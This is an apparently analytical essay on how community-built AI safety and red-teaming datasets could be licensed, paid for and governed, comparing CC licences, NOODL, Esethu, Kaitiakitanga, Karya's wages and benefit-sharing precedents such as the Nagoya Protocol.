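Developers may not need a licence to train on a dataset. American courts may accept some training on copyrighted text as fair use. European Union law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which probably includes AI training, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. An organiser that wants to control training should therefore publish an express reservation that software can read along with its licence.

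Some organisers add a contract to the licence. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), hosted on Mozilla Data Collective, contains recordings in Palula, a language of northern Pakistan. It carries the CC0 waiver, yet its web page forbids users to re-share the recordings or try to identify the speakers. The platform checks who its users are and binds them by contract, so someone who downloads the recordings there and reposts them may be in breach. But a stranger who finds the reposted copy has not agreed to the contract, and CC0 leaves no copyright to enforce against them.

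### CC0, CC BY and share-alike

Under CC0, a developer could test a model on the valley's records, train on them and sell the result, without telling anyone. A troll could also republish them. The best argument for CC0 is that developers could fix failures faster because they wouldn't have to wait for a lawyer.

CC BY permits the same things but requires anyone who shares the records to credit their creators. In safety work, a contributor may not want their name beside a list of insults. Crediting dozens of people is also awkward. Koros and Ogonjo (2025), in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, warn of "attribution stacking", in which a long list of names discourages users from crediting anyone properly. The contributors could solve both problems by asking for credit under the association's name.

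CC BY-SA, the licence in Zindi's rules for the African challenge, adds a share-alike condition, which requires anyone who shares an adapted version to put it under the same licence. Creative Commons defines adapted material as material derived from the original in a way that requires the copyright owner's permission. A translation of the records clearly qualifies, but a filter trained on them probably doesn't, because it consists of numbers that normally reproduce none of the text. The owner would have a better case if a model had memorised the explanations and could reproduce them, but the law on this is unsettled.

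Even if a model counted as adapted material, share-alike applies only when someone shares it. A company that lets the public chat with a model on its own servers has not given anyone a copy. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, recalls a similar gap in software: the GNU Affero General Public License arose because share-alike rules did not cover companies that ran open-source software without distributing it. An organiser could write a similar clause for models that companies offer online.

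The valley probably would not want one. Many companies would refuse to publish a commercial model in return for 500 records, so they would not use the records or fix the failure. Abusers could also run a published filter on their own computers to find insults that get past it.

Share-alike has another drawback for sensitive data. Creative Commons licences forbid users to add legal terms that restrict what the licence allows, so if an organiser released the records under CC BY-SA, a website hosting a copy could not add a term against using them to harass people.

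### Non-commercial terms, banned uses and guardianship

CC BY-NC forbids uses aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment. A university could test chatbots on the valley's records and publish the results. A company would need separate permission to train its paid chatbot on them, and probably also to test it on them. A non-commercial licence therefore keeps out the companies most able to fix the failure. It does little to stop harassment, because people generally don't harass others for money. Adding share-alike, as in CC BY-NC-SA, would not change either result.

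Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which date from 2018, allow most uses but ban named ones, such as harassment or discrimination. They typically require anyone who passes the material on to include the same bans. Developers have mostly applied them to models. If a safety dataset carried such terms, a company could use it to test and train models, and could sell those models. RAIL terms do not require the company to publish its model, which share-alike terms might, but an organiser can extend the bans by contract to any model trained on the data.

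A ban on "generating hateful content" would be sensible for a chatbot, but in a dataset licence it would prohibit red teaming, because testers use the prompts to see whether a model produces such content.

Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence takes its name from a Māori word for guardianship. Its creators wrote that by simply open-sourcing their data they would allow themselves to be "colonised digitally in the modern world". Tarkowski credits the licence with establishing the principles that a guardian looks after the data and that benefits return to the community. Under a safety licence of this kind, a developer could do nothing with the data until it reached an agreement with the guardian. The agreement could cover trained models explicitly, which would avoid arguments over whether a model is adapted material. The licence would work only if the community accepted the guardian and the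 guardian had time to answer requests.

### NOODL

Tiered licences set different conditions for different classes of user. The best-known example for African data is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which Okorie and Omino developed with other researchers. They launched it in Dakar in September 2024, according to *NOODL*, a project page from CIPIT, Omino's law centre at Strathmore University.

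Everyone who shares NOODL data must give credit and put adapted versions under the same licence. Users in countries the World Bank classifies as high-income must also provide a benefit, and Koros and Ogonjo specify that they must do this before using the data. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, which can be money, access to computers, training, or a role for the dataset's creators in building the product.

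Other clauses limit where the data can go. According to Koros and Ogonjo, users in developing countries may share the data only with others in developing countries, and anyone who exports them must check the recipient's location. A user who breaks the terms automatically loses all rights but regains them by correcting the problem within 30 days. If a country stops being a developing country, its users get five years to comply with the stricter terms.

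Sources disagree on the licence's rules for commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data only outside developing countries, so they cannot sell to their own communities. Koros and Ogonjo describe the same restriction. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence and writes that its main effect comes from the benefit requirement.

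If Okorie and Omino's description is right, a start-up in Nairobi could sell a speech tool in London but not in Kisumu. The aim may be to spare people from paying for tools built from their own language, but a start-up that cannot charge local customers may never build the tool. A Kenyan company that wanted to sell a safer local chatbot would face the same difficulty, so before it starts it should get the provider's written answer on whether it may charge local customers.

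The first dataset to use the NOODL licence was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million people in Kenya speak. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the project. The people who helped create the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose NOODL themselves. This is unusual in African language research, where funders often require CC0.

NOODL comes with an optional form, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, on which contributors record what each person did and agree on percentage shares at the start. A similar form would suit red teaming, where it could record the contribution of someone who described an incident in one of Tattle's workshops but did not write the prompt. Agreeing on percentages after a long group discussion would be harder. The organiser should also store the form separately from the prompts, because it lists the names of people who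 supplied hostile material.

### How well NOODL has worked so far

Tarkowski works for Open Future, a European think tank, and wrote the April 2026 assessment for the Mozilla Foundation. Mozilla projects also supported NOODL's development, so Tarkowski had some reason to judge it favourably. Tarkowski praises NOODL as an experiment but notes that it is a single licence on a single dataset. Tarkowski also finds that the benefit terms need more detail and examples, and that it is unclear what a community could do if a company broke them.

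Okorie and Omino acknowledge that licences are hard to enforce. Once data are public, an owner may be unable to trace people who ignore the licence, let alone take them to court. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for all AI developers who use other people's datasets. Such a standard would help, but it would take years, and a licence cannot create it.

The tiers also produce some odd results because they depend on the wealth of a user's country, which is a poor guide to the resources of a particular user. China is not a high-income country by the licence's definition, so its AI companies owe no benefit, although Tarkowski would have expected them to get the same treatment as American ones. If the World Bank reclassified China, its companies would still have the five-year grace period. Te Hiku Media, whose approach to data sovereignty NOODL's creators share, would have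 to provide a benefit because New Zealand is a high-income country.

### Esethu and the Pakistani recordings

During NOODL's consultation, members of Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world, because developing countries also differ in power. Their own licence follows this approach. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) applies the licence to ten hours of speech by eight speakers of isiXhosa, a South African language.

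Anyone may use the Esethu data for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA. Companies need a separate commercial licence, which is free for African companies. A Kenyan start-up could therefore sell its product at home without a fee, but an Indian start-up that owed nothing under NOODL would have to pay under Esethu.

Rajab and colleagues count a company as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The second test helps Africans abroad, but the first could be a loophole because it has no ownership requirement. A foreign developer might qualify by setting up a subsidiary registered and based in Nairobi.

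All proceeds must pay for new datasets in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvestment could turn the ten hours into 893 within a year. They assume that monthly licence revenue starts at 1% of the dataset's production cost and grows by 20% a quarter. Those rates would bring in about 16% of the original cost over the year, enough for fewer than two extra hours at the same price. The projection must therefore depend on other, unexplained assumptions, such as much cheaper recording. Requiring all income to fund more data would suit red teaming less well, since a community may not want its share spent on collecting more insults.

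A third arrangement charges only commercial users. *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*, a blog post about an article in the magazine *Rest of World*, describes voice data that Meesum Alam collected with communities speaking 39 at-risk languages in Pakistan. The communities reportedly made the data free for research and non-commercial use but required for-profit technology companies to negotiate, which Meta did.

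The published records do not fit this account well. *Common Voice for Pakistan* (Alam and Tyers, 2026) describes a one-year, Mozilla-funded project to build an "open" corpus of speech, including poetry and folk songs, in 39 of the country's languages. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, a set of recordings in Pakistan's form of Marwari, lists Alam in its acknowledgements and is under CC0, which allows any company to use it for free. The communities may have other recordings on stricter terms, or Meta may have negotiated for something beyond the public files.

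Communities can choose their own licence on Mozilla Data Collective and decide whether to charge, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, while Mozilla's own speech collection, Common Voice, remains under CC0. In a Mozilla Foundation press release, Alam, who speaks Saraiki, welcomed the chance to share voices "on our own terms". But a community that wants companies to negotiate has to set its terms before releasing its data, because it cannot take back a CC0 dedication.

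### Do tiered licences enclose a commons?

When Okorie and Omino's team first argued for an alternative to standard licences, advocates of openness objected that it might enclose the commons, fencing off a resource that everyone could use. This objection is serious because a researcher who wanted to build a filter for twenty languages might have to negotiate twenty separate benefits. Developers might also leave out languages whose data are hard to get. If everyone used their models anyway, speakers of those languages would be worse off than before.

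Supporters reply that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power. Okorie and Omino illustrate this by continuing the story of Kelebogile, the maker of Setswana videos. She and some friends create annotated text in 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company soon turns it into a translation tool and charges more than local schools, start-ups and many of the contributors can afford.

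Kelebogile's group still has its data, but the company can build a product while the group is still applying for grants. Tarkowski adds that such products can crowd out local ones before they exist. These complaints are hard to combine, however. If the company's tool is too expensive for most Africans, it leaves room for a cheaper local rival. If it is cheap enough to drive out rivals, local people can at least afford it. The more convincing complaint is that the company made money from the contributors' work and gave them nothing back.

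Okorie and Omino also rely on *Blind SA*, a 2022 judgment in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law must take account of the greater barriers to access it creates for people with print and visual disabilities. They argue that a fair licence must likewise treat users differently when their circumstances differ. But the judgment was about removing an obstacle for disadvantaged people, and NOODL instead adds one for users who are better off. The added obstacle helps a start-up in Nairobi only if the benefit reaches the start-up, or if it can use the delay to catch up.

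A simpler defence of tiered licences is that some owners would release nothing without them. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Its creators could not release them because they had no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made the data. A tiered licence would have made that dataset more open. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* reports concerns that the organisation's own licences, especially CC BY and CC0, sometimes enable extractive practices.

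Both sides' arguments are weaker for adversarial prompts. The valley has good reason to keep its explanations from some people, so there is less of a commons to enclose. It also has less reason to fear a powerful company, because it mainly wants existing chatbots to stop recommending white broom for a baby's room. A company that fixes its chatbot meets that need even if no local start-up competes with it. Tiers based on national wealth would charge the American company that could make the fix and give free access to a hostile stranger in the next town.

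### What the licences allow in practice

Suppose the organiser has to choose one of these licences for the 500 records.

| Licence | May a Californian company train a filter on the records and sell it? | May someone publish the explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY | Yes | Yes, with credit |
| CC BY-SA | Yes, and it probably need not share the filter | Yes, with credit and under the same licence |
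| CC BY-NC | No, not without separate permission | Yes, with credit, if the purpose is non-commercial |
| RAIL-style terms | Yes, except for banned uses | Usually, with the bans attached |
| Kaitiakitanga | Only if the guardian agrees | Only if the guardian agrees |
| NOODL | Probably, after providing a benefit | Yes, within limits on where the data may go |
| Esethu | Yes, after paying a fee | Yes, with credit, if the purpose is non-commercial |

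The licences' rules on selling data differ much more than their rules on publishing it, although publication is probably the greater danger to the valley. Only the Kaitiakitanga approach reliably prevents publication.

Organisers of existing safety datasets have mostly dealt with this danger by limiting what they release, as MLCommons did with most of the *AILuminate* prompts and the PLACES team with its images. An organiser in the valley could go further and split each record, releasing the harm labels under CC BY, the prompts on stricter terms, and the explanations only by agreement.

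The African benchmark's licensing is less certain. If the CC BY-SA clause in Zindi's rules covers the attacks, a company may train a commercial model on them, and a troll may republish them with credit. If it does not, developers have no clear permission to use the attacks, though careless ones will probably use them anyway.

### Terms for a safety dataset

A licence for safety data should give separate permissions for testing and training. NOODL and Esethu don't separate them, which is reasonable for speech recordings because people collect them mainly to train models. For adversarial prompts, the licence could allow testing by default and training only where contributors have agreed. It should define training broadly enough to include building filters, building models that grade other models, and generating artificial conversations from the records.

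Testing can lead to accidental training on the dataset, because a company that runs an online chatbot may later train on the prompts that testers type into it. A licence that permits testing should therefore require an account or contract that rules this out.

A ban on offensive use should be based on the user's purpose. It could forbid using the records to harass, threaten or humiliate people, or to train a system to do so. It could also expressly allow tests that provoke hateful replies to find failures. The ban should cover publishing the explanations too. An anonymous troll will ignore these terms, but a website that hosts copies may remove them once it learns of the ban, and companies generally try to obey licences.

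Penalties would need to take effect faster than they do under NOODL, which gives users thirty days to correct a breach. That is fair to a company that has paid late but far too long for someone who has posted the explanations on a forum, so publishing them should end the user's rights immediately.

Finally, the licence needs a provision for urgent repairs. Suppose a chatbot begins telling parents to treat a baby's fever with tea made from white broom, and the plant is poisonous. Under NOODL's ordinary terms, an American developer would have to provide a benefit before it could use the records that explain the problem, and a child could die if negotiations took even a week.

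The organiser could mark records that involve a risk of serious physical harm and allow any developer to use them at once. The developer would have to inform the organiser within two days, use the records only for the repair and report the result. Any benefit would still be due afterwards. Because training is hard to undo, the emergency permission should cover reversible measures, such as a temporary filter rule that blocks advice to give the plant to children, and the developer would still need the ordinary permission to train on the records. Having the organiser mark the records prevents developers from calling every use urgent, but somebody has to be available to mark new records, including at weekends.

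## Payment and other forms of benefit sharing

NOODL lets a dataset's provider choose the benefit that users in rich countries owe. The provider therefore has to work out how much to ask for and who should receive it, which both depend on the reason for paying.

### Three grounds for payment

Contributors can claim wages because they worked. The amount depends on their hours and a fair hourly rate, and the developer owes it even if the product fails. Everyone who did the work should be paid, including someone who described an incident in a workshop but never typed a prompt.

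Contributors can also claim a share of the value that their work created, which could be far more than their wages, or nothing. The community has a good claim to part of that value too, because the contributors drew on customs that belong to all its members. In safety work, though, much of the value comes from preventing harm, which may not bring in revenue. A developer may earn nothing extra, for example, when its chatbot stops recommending funeral flowers for a baby's room.

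Redress is compensation for a burden or a past wrong. In the Havasupai settlement, 41 people shared $700,000, or about $17,000 each. That was far more than a wage for giving blood would be, and it had little to do with what the researchers earned from their papers. In an interview in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan organiser of data labellers, says that some labellers worked for a full month without pay and had nobody to report it to, and that the content they labelled harmed them. Paying the missing wages would settle the first complaint but would not compensate them for the harm.

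Suppose the valley's 500 records each take half an hour to write and explain, and the developer earns $100,000 a year from its chatbot in the region. The figures in this example are invented, except for the pay rate of $5 an hour used below, which is roughly what the Indian data organisation Karya pays.

| Ground | Calculation | Sum | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 250 hours at $5 | $1,250, once | Contributors, according to hours worked |
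| Share of value | 1% of $100,000 | $1,000 a year while the product sells | Contributors and the valley's association |
| Redress | Counselling, and a fund for residents whom someone harasses using the records | $4,000, or more if the harm is serious | Distressed contributors, and residents who took no part |

If an organiser pays only wages, most of the people who bear the risk receive nothing. A redress fund could compensate them if they are harmed, but it does not entitle a developer to publish the explanations.

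### What the African challenge and PLACES paid

Zindi offered $5,000 in prizes for the African challenge, split into $2,000, $1,300, $800, $500 and $400. That is about $1.19 for each of the 4,216 attacks in the final benchmark, or 12 cents for each of the more than 42,000 that entrants submitted. It is also about $16 for each of the 307 people whose work is in the benchmark. But there were five prizes and teams could have at most four members, so at least 287 of the 307 received no cash.

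The winners may not have received the full amounts either. Zindi deducts international transfer fees from prizes of $500 or more and leaves winners to pay any taxes. It sends a team's prize to the team leader, who is responsible for sharing it.

If each attack took ten minutes, entrants worked for about 7,000 hours and the pool paid 71 cents an hour, or about $7 an hour if only the retained attacks count. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with a wage, because an employer normally pays for work that it later rejects. However, ten minutes is a guess, and some entrants may have produced near-copies very quickly.

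The organisers kept the work of 307 people and paid for five places. Zindi could reply that a prize is not a wage, and that entrants also got practice and a chance at points on its platform. This is a good answer in an ordinary software competition, where the sponsor mainly wants the best solution and pays for it. It is weaker here because the organisers also kept the work of entrants they didn't pay.

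For PLACES, Rastogi and colleagues paid the universities an average of $120 to $150 per participant and supervisor. For the 524 known submitters, that comes to $62,880 to $78,600, or very roughly $2.40 to $3 for each of the 26,139 prompt-image pairs. This is probably too low, because it leaves out the supervisors and any Karnataka students whose identities were lost. If every university had recruited the maximum of 200 students and 15 supervisors, the cost would have been about $3.95 to $4.94 per pair.

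These figures also assume that the universities passed on all the money. The universities could adapt the payments, so individual students may have received quite different sums. The two Indian universities paid each student a fixed amount, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt and offered extras such as certificates or internet data.

At $5 an hour, $120 to $150 would cover 24 to 30 hours of work, or two to two and a half hours a week for twelve weeks. That may have been enough for many students, but it was probably low pay for supervisors, who had daily duties.

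### What a developer pays for a failure it fears

In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward in its private biology bounty to $50,000, ten times the African challenge's whole prize pool. To win it, a vetted applicant has to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the model's safeguards throughout a set biosafety test.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because a universal jailbreak in biology is rare, could contribute to a catastrophe, and takes skills that few people have. Most applicants will presumably earn nothing. But the gap suggests that developers pay according to how much a failure worries them, and an insult that only one valley understands is unlikely to worry them much. A community that relied on bounties would therefore depend on the developer's priorities.

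It would also struggle to predict its income. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that outsiders cannot see which reports OpenAI has accepted or why. The post's best guess is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but without published decisions, outsiders cannot check whether the company is also being stingy.

### Karya's wages and royalties

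Karya, whose workers wrote the Samiksha health questions, comes closer than either project to paying on two grounds at once. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Chandrika, a teacher, earned 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of reading aloud in Kannada and was due a 50% bonus once Karya had checked the recordings. NDTV (2026) reported a similar rate of 450 rupees an hour.

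Karya also promises royalties under its own licence, the Karya Public License. Whenever it resells a dataset, all the revenue goes to the people who made it, in proportion to the hours they worked, according to Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage*.

The Policy Circle opinion piece *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* says the royalties have been "thin" because companies would rather buy data outright than track continuing claims. Releasing data openly also limits royalties. About 48,000 people worked on Karya's Project Vaani, a huge collection of Indian dialects, but anyone can now download the dataset for free, so reselling it would leave little money to share.

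Royalties are even more awkward for safety data, because each sale gives another company a copy of the explanations. The valley's contributors would earn the most when the secret they wanted to protect had reached the most companies. They might do better with a yearly fee from one or two developers that agree not to share the records.

By July 2026 Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers, an average of about $22 each. Some of them may never have done a task, and a few have earned much more. One woman who worked on Vaani earned $2,762, even though in 2023 Karya limited each worker to about $1,500 so that others could have a turn. Karya has always described the work as a supplement to other income. Its hourly rate is a good standard for red teaming, but few people could live on what they would earn from the amount of work available.

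### The Nagoya Protocol, hoodia and the Cali Fund

Governments tried to share the benefits of plants and other genetic resources long before anyone tried to share those of AI data. The main treaty is the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which supplements the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. Before studying a plant's genes or biochemistry, a company may need permission from the country that supplies the plant. The company and the provider then agree on terms, which can include royalties, joint research or training. Under the treaty, countries should also ensure that Indigenous peoples consent and share in the benefits when a company uses their knowledge of a plant.

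Like the WIPO treaty on patents, the protocol would not cover the custom about white broom. Its approach of getting consent first and then negotiating terms could still be a model for safety data, but the results so far give little reason to expect much money.

The best-known agreement predates the protocol and concerns hoodia, a succulent that the San chewed to suppress hunger on long hunts. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) patented the plant's appetite-suppressing ingredients in the 1990s without consulting the San, and licensed the patent to a British company. After protests, the CSIR agreed in 2003 to give the San 8% of the milestone payments it received as development progressed, and 6% of its royalties.

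The San's six per cent was a share of the CSIR's income, not of sales. If the CSIR had earned a royalty of 1%, the San would have received six cents for every $100 that customers spent. Pfizer and later Unilever took up the project but dropped it before it led to any sales, so the San received some small milestone payments and no royalties.

A later South African agreement did better because it concerned a product people were already buying. In 2019 the rooibos tea industry agreed to pay the San and Khoi 1.5% of the price farmers receive. The first yearly payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand. A community that contributes to a safety dataset should therefore prefer a small share of a chatbot's existing revenue to a larger share of a product that may never appear.

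Both agreements concerned a single plant, so it was clear which product the payments were owed on. That is much harder to determine when a company uses digital sequence information, the genetic data that scientists publish in online databases, because it can combine thousands of sequences without ever handling a plant. Countries created the Cali Fund in 2024 to address this problem. Companies that use such data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, and nobody has to trace which sequence led to which product. At least half the money is meant to support Indigenous peoples and local communities.

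Payment into the UN's Cali Fund is voluntary. The fund was supposed to raise billions of dollars, but by October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the money came from three companies in more than a year and a half. The share meant for all the world's Indigenous peoples and local communities would be about $3,500, which is less than Zindi's prize pool.

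Countries discussed the fund at a conference in Armenia that month. The president's draft decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the same rates and proposed a working group to develop the system further. In the COP17 Presidency's letter to ministers, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the president asked whether companies should pay on their total revenue or could choose to count only revenue from products that use the data.

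AI developers would surely raise the same question. At 0.1%, a company with $20 billion in revenue would owe $20 million, but only $100 if it could count just its $100,000 of sales around the valley. A levy like the Cali Fund's would avoid the problem of tracing, but it would have to be compulsory, and governments would have to settle which revenue counts before they could collect it.

### Benefits other than money

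A safer AI model is the benefit most closely tied to red teaming, and the only one that automatically reaches people who never took part. In ordinary language technology, for example, Karya worked with more than 400 native speakers of Bhili, an Indian language with about ten million speakers, and says the project produced the first complete language systems in Bhili. Anyone who speaks Bhili can benefit from those systems.

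A developer should not count a safer model as wages for red teamers. The developer already owes its customers a reasonably safe product, and fixing the model also helps the company.

Giving people free access to models costs a developer almost nothing. Access would be useful to an association that wanted to run its own tests, but less useful to residents if the model barely understands their language. As with any testing, the agreement should bar the developer from training on what users type.

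Training can help people find better work. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) describes a programme that prepares workers for more complex tasks, and quotes a mother of young children who had never used a chatbot and now uses ChatGPT confidently. But Karya's figures suggest that skills are not enough. Karya says its top 1% of earners differ from the rest in having continuous access to work and moving up to better-paid tasks, not in their education. An organiser who offers a workshop instead of pay should be able to say what job it leads to.

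Authorship matters most to people with academic careers. The PLACES paper has authors from Google, Harvard and other institutions, but none from the four universities that collected the data. Its acknowledgements thank named faculty members at those universities but no students. Listing hundreds of authors would have been impractical, but the team could have offered authorship to supervisors who helped interpret the results, and let students choose whether to appear in a list of contributors.

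Developers rarely promise to report what they have fixed, although reporting would cost them little. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that community findings "can close the loop" when developers take them seriously, but this leaves developers to decide whether to do so. A contract could require a report within six months. For the valley, the report might state that the developer tested all 500 records, reproduced 310 of the failures, repaired 240, declined to repair 40 and was still working on 30.

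The report should give reasons for the 40 refusals, and show that the repairs did not make the chatbot refuse harmless questions about gardening or weddings. The developer should test again after each major update. If publishing the details would help attackers, the developer could send them to the organiser privately.

### Tracing a model's improvement to particular prompts

Paying each contributor a share of the value requires measuring that value, which the field of data valuation tries to do. The simplest method is to train one model on all the records and another on all but one, then take the difference in their test scores as the value of the omitted record.

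Suppose a safety filter answers 40 of 100 test questions about the valley correctly before training. Two contributors each explain the white broom. Training on either explanation raises the score by 10, but adding the other doesn't raise it further. A third contributor's explanation of which foods mourners avoid adds 5. With all three records, the filter scores 55.

Removing only one of the broom records makes no difference, because the other remains. The simple method therefore values both at zero, and only the person who explained the food gets paid, although the two broom records together account for most of the improvement.

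The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, fixes this. A record's Shapley value is the amount it improves the score when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the records. Each broom record comes before the other in half of the orders, so each is worth 5 points. The food record is also worth 5, and the three values add up to the full 15.

This quickly becomes impractical because each extra record doubles the number of possible training sets. Three records can form eight sets, and 500 records would require more training runs than anyone could complete, so researchers have to estimate the values. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) suggest testing samples of data on small models and predicting the effect on large ones. They acknowledge that it is unclear how well such estimates carry over to other kinds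 of models and tasks.

People could also exploit the system by having friends submit duplicates. If one of the broom contributors got a friend to submit a third copy, each copy would be worth 3.3 points. The pair would collect 6.7 points instead of 5, and the other contributor would lose a third of their share.

The choice of test matters even more than the formula. If the developer's test has no questions about the valley, all three records are worth nothing. Even careful tests can give different results. In *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues), the full version of the Indian evaluation, native speakers ranked GPT-5 last of 14 models when they scored answers one at a time, but second when they compared answers in pairs. If payment depended on such a ranking, a developer could save money by choosing the format.

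There is also nothing to measure when a developer uses the records only for testing, because no model has learned from them. For these reasons, it is usually better to agree on one price for the whole dataset and split the money using a simple rule, such as Karya's, which is based on hours worked. This will overpay some people and underpay others, but everyone can check the calculation.

### Payment as undue pressure

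Good pay can also pressure people into distressing work. Chandrika's $31 was roughly what she earned in a month of teaching, after bus fares. Someone in her position would find it hard to turn down six hours of writing abuse, even if she expected it to give her nightmares.

An offer puts undue pressure on people if it leads them to accept a risk they would otherwise think unreasonable. Low pay does not solve this, because poor people take badly paid work too and then have less money to deal with the consequences. TIME reported that some Kenyan workers on ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour and said the material had left them traumatised. The organiser should therefore reduce the risk first and then pay properly. By 2023, Karya had turned down four offers of content moderation work because the work would have exposed people to traumatising material.

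The way an organiser pays may matter as much as the amount. A fee per prompt, as in Ghana and Nigeria, encourages a distressed student to keep writing. A competition encourages people to write many attacks for a small chance of a prize. Hourly pay is safer, especially if people who stop early still receive the full amount for the session, as in Kim and colleagues' Korean study.

A payment to the community can also put pressure on individuals. If a developer offers the valley a clinic in return for 500 records, neighbours may blame anyone who refuses to write one. The association should agree on its payment before recruitment begins, and the sum should not depend on how many residents take part.

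### Money that stops on the way

Intermediaries between contributors and a developer can keep most of what the developer pays. Workers at a data centre in Mumbai told Manu Chopra, one of Karya's founders, that they earned 30 rupees an hour. He told TIME that the going rate for the data was at least ten times that.

The pattern is similar in much larger deals. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known deals to sell or license data for AI. Only six mentioned any share of revenue for the people who made the material, and only one of those had a published amount, $2,500. The deals with published prices were worth at least $677.3 million in total. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Most of the 73 prices are secret, so the true share going to the people who made the material could be higher, but it would have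 to be much higher to look fair.

Some intermediaries pass on a far larger share to workers. Karya says that 81% of its revenue from data contracts in the last fiscal year went directly to workers as wages. In 2023, however, grants covered the salaries of all its full-time staff. An organiser without donors would have to keep more than 19% to pay for staff, counsellors and a lawyer. A strict cap on overheads could therefore drive out the most careful organisers.

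Publishing the amounts would be more useful than a cap. The organiser could tell contributors what it received from the developer, what it kept and what it spent the money on. Universities could do the same, since otherwise a student in a project like PLACES cannot tell whether the full payment arrived.

Nonprofit groups can also go unpaid. The data workers on Samiksha earned well above the Indian minimum wage, but the 14 civil-society groups that supplied its themes received nothing for their time, as Bhat and colleagues report. Advice that a health worker gives in an interview is labour, just as it would be if they typed it into a form.

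### Can models write the tests themselves?

A community's bargaining power depends partly on what the developer would do without the community. If a model could write good tests about the valley's customs for a fraction of a cent each, few developers would pay a person $3 to write one.

Models can already do part of this work. Summarizing other research, Rastogi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that synthetic data generated by models is "quite effective" at revealing culturally specific harms and helps to test known cultural concepts on a large scale, but often lacks the variety of real people's language and circumstances. PLACES did not compare students with a current model given the same instructions, and models have improved a great deal since the team collected its data.

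A model can write a test about the white broom only if it has learned the custom. For a famous taboo, such as serving pork to Muslims, it has plenty of sources, so developers hardly need to pay anyone for more examples. Perhaps nobody has ever written down the rule about the broom. The price of examples is therefore likely to fall quickly for well-known customs and take longer to fall for unwritten ones.

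Even for those, their position weakens after the first handover. Once a model has one explanation, it can write hundreds of variations, much as *UbuntuGuard* built new material from Amplify's queries. Human judgments have a similar effect. Bhat and colleagues collected about 150,000 assessments from native speakers, then used evaluation data to bring automated judges closer to human preferences. This made the judges more reliable, but they still had limitations in multilingual settings. Each project of this kind makes the next one a little easier to do with fewer people.

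Ordinary users may compete with the contributors even more than synthetic prompts do. If a grandmother in the valley tells a chatbot that its advice about white broom is horrifying, a developer that trains on conversations could learn the custom for free. Withholding the contributors' records might then have no effect.

This mostly threatens contributors' claim to a share of the value. They can still demand wages for hours worked, and residents can still demand redress if someone uses the records against them. It would be sensible for contributors to take their wages at the start and to charge for generated variations in the first contract, because they may not get to negotiate a second.

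Even if models became excellent at writing tests, developers would still have a reason to pay some local people. A model can flag a picture of a left-handed wave as possibly offensive to Ghanaians, but Ghanaians have to confirm that it is and say whether they would want a chatbot to refuse to draw it. Checking tests would take fewer people and hours than writing thousands of prompts, so the total paid to communities could fall even if the hourly rate rose.

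## Who controls access and reuse after collection

After a developer and the valley's association agree on a licence and a price for the 500 records, other people will ask for them too, some years after the organiser's grant has run out. Somebody has to read each request, refuse the bad ones and notice when an approved user breaks the terms.

### Five ways to handle a request

| Form of control | What happens to a request | Who can refuse it |
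|---|---|---|
| Open release | There is no request, because anyone can download the file | Nobody |
| Gating by the research team | The applicant fills in a form, and the researchers check who is asking and why | The researchers |
| Community review board | Staff check the form, then members of the community discuss it | The board, if its decisions bind the organiser |
| Data trust or cooperative | Trustees, or a board that the members elect, apply written rules | The trustees or the elected board |
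| Platform | The applicant accepts the licence online and may also need the provider's approval | The dataset's provider |

Open release saves time, but the organiser cannot reverse it. Dreadnode's *Adversarial datasets* describes a library of 857 public red-teaming datasets. The company republishes 497 of them so that any organisation can load them into its tests. This reuse is legitimate because Dreadnode keeps the original licences and credits. But an organiser who found a dangerous record after release would have to trace every republished copy.

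Under gated access, a data holder releases data only to users it has approved. To request the withheld test set from Google's *Adversarial Nibbler*, the repository for the earlier image-generator challenge, people fill in a form justifying their use. Researchers who control access know their data well and can often answer requests quickly, but they change jobs and may have their own reasons to favour some applicants.

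A review board includes people from the community. If it only advises, the organiser can approve a request for access or reuse over the board's objections, so the organiser should state in writing whether the board's decisions are binding.

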